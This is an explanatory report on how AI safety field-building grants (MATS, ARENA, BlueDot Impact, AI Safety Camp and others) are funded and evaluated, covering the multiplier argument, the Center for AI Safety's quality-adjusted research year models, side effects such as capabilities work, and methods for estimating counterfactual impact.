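# Indirect effects in the evaluation of AI safety field-building grants

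## What field-building grants pay for and what counts as a side effect

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Some people in the field study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, a problem called alignment. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, work on regulation, protect AI companies against theft, or forecast how fast the technology will advance. The field is small. Dewi Erwan, who heads the training organisation BlueDot Impact, estimated in October 2026 that roughly two to three thousand people worked in it full time.

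Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or coordination of people working on AI safety. Philanthropists pay for courses, fellowships, student groups, conferences and shared offices, hoping that some participants will go on to do useful safety work for years. But some participants will take jobs making AI more powerful, or leave other work that mattered. A programme can also change an AI company's reputation or the character of the community around the programme. People in the field disagree about how large these effects are and whether they could make a grant bad overall even if it looks good.

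### The programmes

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, calls field-building "capacity-building". Its standing call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers projects that help new people into work on AI risk, support people already doing that work, or add to public discussion of the subject. The call is not primarily meant to fund research. An academic lab is unlikely to get general funding for its experiments this way, though it could get money for a training programme it hosts. The funder concedes that the line between capacity-building and research is fuzzy. Some overlap is unavoidable because research fellows usually learn to do research by doing it.

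MATS, a twelve-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London, is one of the more expensive programs. Each fellow works under a mentor, often from an AI company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind or from a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, plus housing, food and travel. It counted 631 alumni by August 2026.

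ARENA is a five-week engineering bootcamp in London. Participants build small language models, study how they work internally, train systems by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for good outcomes) and write tests of what models can do. The course that ran in May and June 2026 received 571 applications, and 26 people finished it.

BlueDot Impact works with far more people, but less intensively. It began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, and more than 10,000 people have since taken its free online courses, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. It has a staff of 20 and has raised $71 million. It now also makes grants, and has awarded $12.6 million to people who want to change careers or start projects.

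AI Safety Camp is much cheaper than MATS. It puts volunteers into online teams for three months, with each team working on a project chosen in advance. In their Manifund fundraiser, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the organisers calculated that $40,000, added to about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, would let them run 25 projects. MATS spends about that much on stipends and computing for one and a half fellows.

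Grants also fund student groups, which run reading groups and retreats at universities. An organisation called Kairos advises and funds many of them. People often move from one programme to another. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, joined a reading group at Harvard, met Redwood's chief executive at the group's retreat, went through MATS and then took a job at Redwood. Several grants could plausibly be credited with a career like his, so it is hard to say what any one of them achieved.

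### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Asya Bergal (2026), a member of its capacity-building team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team had 11 staff in early 2026, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team that funds technical research gave a similar amount, according to MATS's page *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The same page advertises places for MATS fellows as junior grantmakers on the technical team, so MATS, one of Coefficient Giving's biggest grantees, also trains people to investigate grants for it.

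The sums have since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and a forecast of over $1 billion for 2026. These totals combine technical safety, security and field-building, with no separate figure for field-building. If field-building kept its 2025 share, it would receive over $400 million in 2026, but that estimate is probably too crude, because the organisation's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to a new research group.

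Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also decide faster than they used to. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation about it, they approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), says a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. At that pace, grantmakers have little time to trace a grant's indirect effects unless somebody decides that those effects matter.

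The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its S-Process, about a dozen evaluators each draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much good each further dollar would do. Tallinn draws similar curves for how far to defer to each evaluator. Software combines all the curves into a set of grants, and Tallinn can then adjust the amounts. In the 2025 round, the fund recommended a total of $34.33 million, including $289,000 for MATS and $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

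The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals at the start of a career. In total, it gave just under $35 million in more than 820 grants from 2017 on, about as much as Tallinn's 2025 round alone. The fund is now closing. One of its managers writes in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Some of the grants that the writer liked best had also created legal or reputational risk for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement of people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. EA Funds, which runs the charity's grantmaking funds, has launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with an initial $1 million or so. The new fund has promised quarterly reports explaining a selection of its grants, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and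 Resilience Fund* includes an outside evaluation of it in early 2027.

Manifund is a website where projects publicly ask for money. A project sets a minimum and a goal, donors pledge, and they get their money back if the project misses the minimum. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Manifund moved $6 million in 2025 through 234 grants, an average of about $26,000. The funders overlap here too. When Remmelt Ellen appealed on Manifund for the *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match each dollar.

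### The multiplier argument

To explain why a funder might pay for recruits instead of research, Bergal starts from what advocates call the multiplier effect. Someone who works on AI safety could spend a little time on that work, or use it to persuade an equally talented friend to take up the work for life. If the friend agrees, the field gains almost a whole second career, which nearly doubles the recruiter's lifetime impact.

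Suppose a recruiter and a potential recruit each have T working years left, and the recruiter spends t years recruiting. Let p be the chance of bringing in someone who would otherwise have stayed out, and q the value of a year of the recruit's work relative to a year of the recruiter's. Working alone yields T years of output. Recruiting first yields an expected (T − t) + pqT years, which is larger whenever pq is greater than t/T. If both have forty years left and one year of recruiting is certain to bring in someone equally able, the total is 79 years instead of 40. Recruiting can be worthwhile even when it is unlikely to succeed, since in this example pq only has to exceed 1/40.

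Bergal says the argument depends on two premises. One is about how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been, which enters the algebra through q. An exceptional researcher gives up more by stopping to recruit. Bergal has no rigorous way to compare the two uses of time, but judges that many of the latest hires at safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining field-building organisations. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, is less sure. In remarks that Bergal prints, Shlegeris says it is very unclear whether Redwood's approach or MATS's has done more for technical safety research, though MATS looks at least competitive.

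The other premise is that people are persuadable, so that p is not tiny. Bergal bases this on surveys by the funder's own staff. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents listed a programme the team was funding among the four main influences on their careers.

If AI will transform the world within four years, T is effectively 4, and the threshold for a year of recruiting rises from one in forty to one in four. Readers raised this objection in the comments on Bergal's essay. Bergal replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, and that the objection has some force mainly for programmes aimed at high school students.

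The algebra does not require q to be positive, and it multiplies the effect of a recruit who does harm in the same way. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who founded the grant platform Lightcone Commons, argued that some field-building is predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad. He considers the main question to be whether a programme puts people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI and gaining power, or where they favour helping others understand what is going on.

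### One fellowship, followed through

Suppose a funder pays for ten fellows on MATS's terms. Stipends and computing alone cost $432,000. A year later seven of the ten work in AI safety, a little below the 75% that MATS reports for alumni who finished before 2026.

The direct effect of a grant is the result the funder is paying for. For example, Open Philanthropy gave ARENA £845,790 in January 2025 with the stated purpose of preparing people for technical roles in AI alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Estimating the direct effect requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme. Suppose seven of a fellowship's ten fellows become safety researchers, but four of those seven would have found safety jobs anyway. The fellowship then added three people to the field, plus whatever the other four do better or sooner because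 of it.

Everything else the grant causes is an indirect effect, whether good or bad, intended or not. An eighth fellow, who used to design websites, uses the new skills to join a team that trains larger models at an AI company. Work that mainly makes AI more powerful is called capabilities work. One of the three added safety researchers used to run vaccination campaigns, and nobody as good has taken over. Two others from the seven join the safety team at the same AI company, which points to that team when politicians ask whether the company can be trusted. Another starts a student group that brings in five more people. This is a welcome indirect effect, unless the funder was paying for it, in which case it is a direct one. The last two fellows go back to their old jobs.

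The counterfactual applies to harms as well as benefits. If the web designer would have joined the AI company anyway, the fellowship did not cause that move, though it may have made the designer more productive there.

Downside risk is the chance that a grant leaves the world worse off, rather than merely achieving nothing. If the program had not affected any of the ten fellows, the funder would have wasted $432,000. But if the eighth fellow's work does more harm than the three added researchers can make up for, the funder would have done better not to make the grant.

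The side effects that matter most for judging these grants are the following:

- Some alumni make AI more capable, which can speed up the progress that safety researchers are trying to keep pace with.
- Field-building may have helped to create today's AI companies, and it may lend them credibility that they have not earned.
- A growing community changes in its norms and in the quality of its thinking, for better or worse.
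- Recruits leave other causes and academic fields, which lose their work.
- A scandal at one project can cost unrelated projects their donors, recruits and public trust.

### Four ways to treat a side effect

An evaluator can estimate a side effect by putting a number or a range on it and including that in the verdict. When a reader of Bergal's essay worried that training programmes lead people into capabilities work, another reader used a survey of MATS alumni to calculate how many had gone into capabilities for every hundred in safety. Such an estimate may be badly wrong, but other people can check it and dispute its inputs.

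An evaluator can also screen out the projects or people most likely to cause the effect. ARENA does this openly because it teaches skills that are useful for AI development in general. One of its two main admission criteria is how likely an applicant is to pursue safety instead, and it advertises mostly through channels that people interested in safety already read. Screening should reduce the harm, but it doesn't measure how much remains.

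An evaluator can also mention an effect without estimating its size. In an appendix, Bergal acknowledges that field-building can misrepresent important ideas to the public, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or empower individuals who make the community worse. Bergal counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor convicted of fraud, as a substantial negative, but still judges that the good has clearly outweighed the harm. That judgement may well be right, but Bergal gives no numbers that a reader who doubts it could use to recalculate.

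Finally, an evaluator can leave the effect out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement lists its grants to MATS and AI Safety Camp as general support, with no reasons for or against. An evaluator who worried about MATS alumni joining AI companies could have drawn a lower curve for MATS without anyone outside the process knowing. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers likewise see private information about the groups they fund. An effect missing from the published record may therefore still have influenced the decision, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

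## How a cost-effectiveness model of a training programme works

Few people have published a calculation of what a field-building programme achieves per dollar. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does safety research and trains newcomers to the field, released one of the most detailed attempts, a set of models covering seven programmes, and their code. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four programmes for school pupils and university students. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize and two conference events for people who already work in machine learning. The Center wanted the models to support its decisions rather than determine them.

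The models quantify a grant's direct effect. Because the Center published each step, readers can also see where each side effect is left out.

### The quality-adjusted research year

The Center measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) that a research scientist of average ability does now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. The model scales any other year of work up or down from there, and adds up the years over a career:

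QARYs per participant = ∫ from year 0 to year 60 of (research labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

The seven factors work as follows:

- Research labour is the fraction of a full-time year that the person spends on research.
- Scientist-equivalence converts between jobs. A research scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1.
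- Ability compares the person with the average machine learning researcher, who counts as 1.
- Relevance compares topics. The Center gives 10 to research on trojans (hidden triggers that make an AI model misbehave) and 0 to topics that it thinks have little to do with safety.
- Productivity is the person's output relative to their own peak. It is about 0.5 for someone halfway through a PhD.
- The time discount makes research worth 20% less for each year that it lies in the future.
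- The last factor is the chance that the person still works in AI at all.

The Center set the weights for jobs, ability and topics by asking how many hours of one kind of work it would give up for an hour of another. The weights are therefore value judgements as much as measurements, and another funder could reasonably choose different ones. For example, ARENA trains research engineers, so a funder who accepted the weight of 0.1 for engineers would value ARENA much less than a funder who considered good engineers as useful as scientists.

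The benefit of a programme is the QARYs its participants are likely to produce with the programme, minus the QARYs they would produce without it. The programme's cost-effectiveness is this benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

### Ten undergraduates and $200,000

The Center introduces the formula with a made-up programme that costs $200,000 and takes ten undergraduates. They graduate two years from now and work until the end of the sixty-year window, which gives each of them 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so their scientist-equivalence is 0.02. To keep the sum simple, every student has average ability, works on adversarial robustness at peak productivity, never leaves AI, and loses nothing to the time discount. Each student then produces

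0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs.

Without the programme, the same student works on topics with a relevance of 0, so the product is 0. The programme therefore adds 1.16 QARYs per student and 11.6 in all. It costs $200,000, which works out to 58 QARYs per $1 million.

Some of these simplifications are very generous to the programme. The example assumes that none of the students would have done useful safety research otherwise. If half of them would have worked on adversarial robustness anyway, the score would fall to 29. Leaving out the time discount inflates the score even more. At a discount rate of 20% a year, 58 years of work starting two years from now are worth about 2.9 years of work done today, so the score would fall from 58 to about 2.9.

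### The results

The full models replace the made-up inputs with estimates for actual programmes, although the student group is a composite of several groups at top universities. Two of the events took place at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. For comparison, the Center also worked out what it would get by paying a very able researcher to switch to trojans research.

| Programme | What it is | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
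|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | Ten-day programme and scholarship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | Summer course on machine learning safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| PhD student | Comparison: five years of funding | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group | Intensive group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research scientist | Comparison: one year of funding | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
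| Undergraduate stipends | Payments to students for safety research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | Talks, papers and awards | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | Evening event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

On these figures, a $5,200 social does about 6,000 times as much good per dollar as the Atlas Fellowship, and about 170 times as much as paying an outstanding scientist. The Center did not conclude that funders should pay only for socials. Socials are hard to scale up, and a funder with a large budget would probably want several kinds of programme. The comparison is also unfair to Atlas, which had broader aims than producing safety researchers. Atlas's organisers were too busy to check the inputs, so the Center tried to choose generous ones.

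The Center valued one year of one scientist's work at 84 research years, and readers wondered how the figure could be so high. The Center assumed that the scientist is ten times as able as average and moves to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. These factors multiply to 100, and discounting within the year and a small productivity adjustment reduce that to 84. The PhD student's figure is lower because the lower job weight and lower productivity outweigh the four extra years. The scientist's figure does not include people they would go on to mentor, though one reader guessed that it did. Another reader found every ability setting in the code equal to 1 and asked where the factor of ten for ability came from.

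### What drives the numbers

The conference events owe most of their advantage to their low cost per person, which was about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize, compared with $500,000 for the scientist. The estimated effect on each person is small. For the prize, the Center guessed that entrants' research had an average relevance of 5.05 beforehand and 5.15 afterwards. The events still score well because this small effect is multiplied by many people and many years.

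This makes the result for the social fragile. The Center counted anyone who stayed longer than about five minutes as an attendee. A reader who worked through the code found that, in the model, the social raised the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257, a gain of about 25%, and produced about half a QARY per attendee. The reader was surprised that one evening could do so much. The gain was an assumption, since nobody had compared the attendees' research before and after the event.

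The effect of each factor is easier to see in the student programmes. Undergraduate stipends score 560 QARYs per $1 million under the toy example's assumptions, but with their real cost and number of students. Adding the students' chances of getting research jobs raises this to 2,600. Adding ability and relevance raises it to 18,000, almost entirely through relevance, because these students have roughly average ability in the model. Productivity, departures from AI and the time discount then reduce it to 340. These last three factors reduce Atlas's score more, by a factor of about 70, because school pupils start doing research so late, but they reduce the student group's score by a factor of only about 20, since some of its members are already PhD students.

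The Center defends the 20% discount by arguing that a research topic often starts with a handful of people and grows exponentially, so somebody who arrives early can influence everyone who comes later. If researchers had begun a topic one year sooner, it might now have 20% more people. The Center thought even 30% was plausible, especially if powerful AI is close. At 20%, one year of research today is worth about six years done eight years from now. But some people think the best safety work has to wait for more advanced AI systems, and they might prefer later research. The student group ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

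Relevance affects a programme's score more than any other input. The Center estimates that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change the score a thousandfold. For example, a hypothetical prize resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge but costs $15,000 less and concerns power aversion, a topic to which the Center gives a relevance of 100 instead of 10. It scores 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 390 for the real prize. Other inputs have much less effect. When the Center varied costs and job prospects for the student programmes, every score changed by less than a factor of three.

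### Where the inputs came from

The Center for AI Safety took its default values from surveys of people who run such programmes and from its own staff. It published them in a spreadsheet, *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*, with a separate tab for the values that were most contentious and hardest to define. The Center acknowledged that most assumptions came second-hand after "a short moment of thought", and that staff then adjusted them to fit together and to match the Center's views.

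The weakest input is probably the estimate of how a programme changes what participants work on. The Center asked practitioners what people researched before and after a programme, then multiplied the answers by its own relevance weights. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* acknowledges that this method is not robust enough for such an important number, and recommends comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

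Readers raised the same point. One asked which inputs reflected the Center's own opinions and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys. Another did not see why the practitioners believed their numbers. The Center replied that the ranking of the professional programmes did not depend much on these guesses, because the assumed effects on research topics differed only about twofold between programmes, while costs per participant differed about twentyfold. The reader objected that the ranking would change if workshops actually redirected a hundred times as many people as socials did.

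### Where side effects drop out

Of the ten fellows described earlier, the fellowship added three to the field. Those three count in its favour, as does any improvement in the work of the other four who went into safety. The web designer who joined a team training larger AI models would probably count as 0. In the Center's worked examples, research with little relevance to safety has a weight of 0, so a career spent making AI more powerful scores the same as a career outside research.

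A different weight could change the conclusion. Suppose nine of the ten undergraduates in the toy example do what the Center assumed, and the tenth does research with a relevance of −9. The nine add 10.44 QARYs and the tenth subtracts 10.44, so the $200,000 produces no net QARYs. The −9 is only an illustration, and the right number depends on how much harm capabilities work does.

A programme can get a negative score even without negative weights, because the model subtracts the value of what participants would have done otherwise. If a course persuades somebody to leave trojans research for adversarial robustness, the relevance of that person's work falls from 10 to 1. The model also allows for students who drift away from relevant topics after a PhD, but this only reduces the programme's benefit, and by the same amount whether the person moves to a harmless topic or a dangerous one.

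The framework gives no value to work outside technical research, including that of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders. If a programme turned a future safety researcher into an excellent government adviser, the model would record the loss of a researcher but give no value to the adviser's work. It also doesn't count the work given up by the fellow who used to run vaccination campaigns.

The Center names three further omissions: interactions between programmes, threshold effects and diffuse effects. Programmes interact when several contribute to one career, and evaluating each separately can then credit the same career several times. A threshold effect might occur if a field needed a certain number of researchers before universities would hire in it. Diffuse effects, such as a change in an AI company's reputation or a community's norms, are spread thinly over many people.

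These omissions can make a grant's score higher or lower than its true value. The score can be too low because the model adds up only the work of a programme's own participants, which leaves out the five people brought in by the fellow who started a student group.

Adding the missing harms would be difficult even with good estimates of them. An evaluator who measured a harm in, say, months of faster AI progress would have to compare it with a benefit that can change a thousandfold depending on the relevance weights. Measuring both in research years would help, because the time discount and career length would then affect harm and benefit in similar ways and largely cancel out. The evaluator would still have to decide how relevant each kind of research is.

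### Later models

The Center's models are now more than three years old, and MLSS had already been discontinued when they were published. A reader asked whether the Center had changed its programmes because of the results or still relied on the approach, and got no reply under the post. The models influenced others for a while. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, a plan for helping university groups, Covarrubias (2023) cited them as early evidence that field-building was especially cost-effective. But Covarrubias called them "pretty simplistic" and suspected that they missed spillover effects important enough to change how student groups should work.

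Chen and Abramovitch observed in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025) that people rarely calculate cost-effectiveness in AI safety. Their unit for videos, which resembles the QARY, multiplies viewing time by weights for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment with what the evaluators want people to hear.

AI Safety Camp commissioned a simpler model of its own work from Arb Research, whose directors are alumni of the camp. In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin of Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. With about 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000, the camp would spend between $6,000 and $60,000 per new researcher, and most plausibly $12,000 to $30,000.

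In the discussion that followed, a reader pointed to the Center's model, and one of the assessment's two authors converted the camp's result into QARYs. If a new researcher does the equivalent of ten years' work and costs $30,000, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million. Somebody familiar with the Center's framework replied that, at a 20% discount rate, even an endless career adds up to only about five discounted years. The author corrected for this, assumed that only half the recruits become scientists, and got about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before the recruits start work would halve that figure again.

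Holton and Yagudin explicitly assume that the camp has no negative effects on its participants or on the field. They also assume that more safety research is good, and warn that this could be wrong if the research is ineffective or increases the risk from AI. Their estimated cost per researcher would stay the same in that case, but a low cost would no longer be a reason to fund the camp.

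## How evaluators find out what alumni would have done anyway

AI Safety Camp's cost per new researcher depends on how many participants became researchers because of the camp. Every estimate of a programme's effects, including its harms, needs a similar figure.

Suppose a programme has N participants, of whom a share a end up in a certain kind of job and a share b would have done so without the programme. The programme then moved N(a − b) people into that kind of job, and it caused a fraction (a − b)/a of the placements seen among its alumni. Programmes often publish a, the placement rate, but b is harder to determine because nobody can observe it directly.

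The fraction of careers that a programme caused can differ between good and bad outcomes. If 75 of 100 alumni work in safety and 5 work on capabilities, the ratio is fifteen to one. But if the programme caused 20% of the safety careers and 80% of the capabilities careers, it added 15 people to safety and 4 to capabilities, a ratio of less than four to one. If those percentages were swapped, the ratio would be sixty to one.

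A placement rate is weak evidence of how many people a course brought into a field. For example, of the 342 people who joined an early BlueDot Impact course in 2022, 123 (36%) worked roughly full time on AI safety two years later. But 18 participants already worked in the field when they applied, so the increase was 105. Of those 105, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered it without the course. The course could therefore have brought in 31% of participants or less than 6%. The share is probably in between, since many people who plan a career change never make it.

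Evaluators also need to know who would have filled the job if the alumnus had not. If the employer would have hired somebody equally good, the programme changed who does the work but not how much of it gets done. The same is true when an AI company hires a fellow for its capabilities team. Evaluators would have to ask employers who else was on the shortlist. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has come close to doing this, noting 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

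Replacement may be common for junior researchers. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026, roughly as many people as already work in AI safety full time. Żurek thought senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers were scarcer. Even a programme that adds nobody to the field can save employers the work of finding and testing candidates, but that is a much smaller benefit than a new career in AI safety.

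### Asking people who are already in the field

Coefficient Giving has twice surveyed people with promising careers about what influenced them. In 2020, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it asked advisers to recommend people whose work looked especially valuable. It invited 242 of them, offering each $200, and 217 responded. Open Philanthropy expected the questionnaire to take two hours, but it probably took closer to three.

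Respondents first described what had made them likely to do more good than siblings or classmates with similar abilities and backgrounds, and picked the four most important factors. They then rated how much each of 34 named organisations, writings and discussion groups had helped or hindered them. The questionnaire also covered whether another event would have had a similar effect. But the main measures Open Philanthropy published count mentions and ratings, which show which influences people consider important rather than which ones they needed.

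The answers also changed with the form of the question. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose influences from a list that included it, and 13th or 15th when they named influences without a list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation or text as a top factor and later ranked a different one above it. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended mostly ignoring its ranking, because they had run the survey and could see who gave each answer.

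The survey is weakest at measuring harm. For nearly all of the 34 influences, negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points. But Rose warns in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the data come mainly from success stories. If a student group had put someone off the subject entirely, that person would not have been invited. Some of the advisers who chose the respondents also worked for organisations on the list.

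Bergal uses the 60% figure from the 2023 survey, which had 329 respondents, to argue that people are persuadable. A quarter of respondents named a university group among their top four influences, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named a conference run by the effective altruism movement. Only six named MATS, which was still new in 2020 to 2022, the period the answers mostly cover. Bergal concedes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations it was funding, and that knowing who was asking may have primed them. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

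Even an unbiased version of this survey would not provide b. It starts from people who succeeded, so it cannot show how many others went through the same programme and did nothing. Several programmes can also claim the same career, as with the Center for AI Safety's models. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, credits a personal grant, MATS, conversations with people in the San Francisco Bay Area and the donors who supplied Apollo's starting capital. If Apollo needed all four, each can truthfully be credited with the whole organisation. A funder deciding whether to pay for one of them can use that figure, but a funder who adds up the credit for all four counts Apollo four times.

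### Asking the alumni of one programme

Surveying all of a programme's alumni avoids selecting only the successes, at least if most reply. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four cohorts, 46% of the total. Of these, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 70%, MATS caused between 16% and 55% of the publications, depending on how many respondents chose each answer. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.

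Fewer alumni reported large gains in speed or quality. One in ten thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14% said one to six months, and 8% thought MATS had made the work much better. MATS also asked about negative effects. One alumnus replied that they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and were less than 70% sure that this was a change for the better, though an evaluator counting career changes would record them as a success.

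Of these alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. A critic of the programme's evidence inferred that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but people may also be willing to work unpaid because they see no other way in. The alumni's answers are therefore better evidence about the effect of the stipend than about the effect of the mentoring.

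A later survey, from 2025, received 123 replies. MATS treats the results as evidence of an upper bound, because successful alumni were more likely to respond. When alumni explained how the fellowship had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may mainly help one applicant get a job that another would have taken.

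### Counting careers from the outside

Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* combined a survey with a search of participants' publications. Among 101 people from three online camps, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so afterward, not counting their camp project. The evaluators then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction.

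The survey had 24 respondents. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The results give four possible conversion rates:

| Method | Share converted | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| First publication after the camp | 20.8% | $3,000–$14,000 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% | $4,000–$18,000 |
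| First publication, without earlier research experience | 7.9% | $8,000–$38,000 |
| Survey, assuming that the camp converted no non-respondents | 1.6% | $38,000–$188,000 |

The costs use the same attendance and budget range as the evaluators' own estimate. The evaluators considered 7.9% the most reasonable rate and so settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. Sam Holton, the lead investigator, had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed and was surprised to find several clear cases.

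Still, a first publication after a camp does not show that the camp caused it. People sign up because they are already interested, and some would have published a year later anyway. Arb also had ties to the camp it assessed. The camp's organisers commented on a draft, and Arb's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp was its own co-founder, Gavin Leech. Holton had no such connection and investigated independently.

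### The missing comparison group

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group of any kind. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Some placement rates appeared only where a programme had a reason to impress, such as the 90% that LASR Labs, a research programme in London, gave in recruitment posts. By then, donors had spent at least $70 million on such programmes.

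ML4Good, which runs free eight-day residential bootcamps, was not included in the audit, but the audit prompted it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. ML4Good gives its response rate, tries to extrapolate to alumni who did not reply and reports the full cost per outcome. It chose its measures before surveying alumni, though not before running the bootcamps. It has no comparison group but aims to have one for its next cohort.

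Comparison groups are feasible in ordinary job training. Generation (2026), a charity that trains people for work in several countries, compares its graduates with people of similar background who did not take its courses. It reports employment rates 19 to 42 percentage points higher for graduates. People who sign up for training may be more determined than others with similar backgrounds, so the true effect could be smaller.

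The auditor proposed using rejected applicants, who have at least shown the same interest. Most programmes score applications and turn away far more people than they admit. An applicant just below the admission line is probably about as able as one just above it. If Y is 1 for somebody who works full time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision and 0 for everybody else, then

effect at the line = average Y just above it − average Y just below it.

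In a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot applicants' outcomes against their application scores, fit a curve on each side of the admission cutoff and measure the jump between them. They need no new survey, because applicants' employers and publications are largely public, but the programme would need either fresh consent or a documented legal basis to reuse its application data. To limit cherry-picking, the auditor recommended publishing the plan in advance and having somebody who does not know which applicants got in classify the outcomes.

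The design assumes that scores near the cutoff are noisy, which is probably true. When a senior researcher re-rated 60 junior AI safety researchers some time later, the average rating on a ten-point scale hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. One of the two who had done best had initially seemed below average.

Small sample sizes are a bigger obstacle. If about half of each group ends up in safety work, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more with 50 people in each group, and about 14 or more with 200. Fitting the curves requires even more people, so programmes would probably have to pool their data.

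MATS has more applicants than most programs, but a score cut-off alone does not determine who is admitted. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. Software based on a language model scored them, about 600 advanced to the last stage, and mentors ranked those who had applied to work with them. About 120 received offers. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes how some applicants advanced despite scoring below the cut-off.

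The score cut-off is a poor place to measure the effect of the fellowship. If crossing it raises an applicant's chance of a fellowship by 10 percentage points, and the fellowship raises the chance of a safety career by 20 points, then crossing the cut-off raises the chance of a safety career by only 2 points. Detecting that difference would take nearly 10,000 people on each side. Evaluators would do better to compare the last applicant each mentor accepted with the next one on that mentor's list. With about 100 mentors, that could provide roughly 100 pairs per cohort.

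Some rejected applicants apply again. In the same cohort, 26% had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Others presumably join ARENA or another programme. Comparing them with accepted applicants then measures what MATS adds over the next-best option. A funder choosing between the two needs to know this, but the comparison understates what the programmes achieve together.

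### Drawing lots

A programme could instead pick twice as many good applicants as it has places and draw lots. The two groups would then differ only by chance before the programme began, and the result would apply to all the good applicants instead of only those near the admission cutoff. The main objection is fairness, because the best applicant might lose the draw. Supporters reply that panels cannot rank good applicants reliably, and that a programme could announce the rules beforehand and certify that the losers had qualified.

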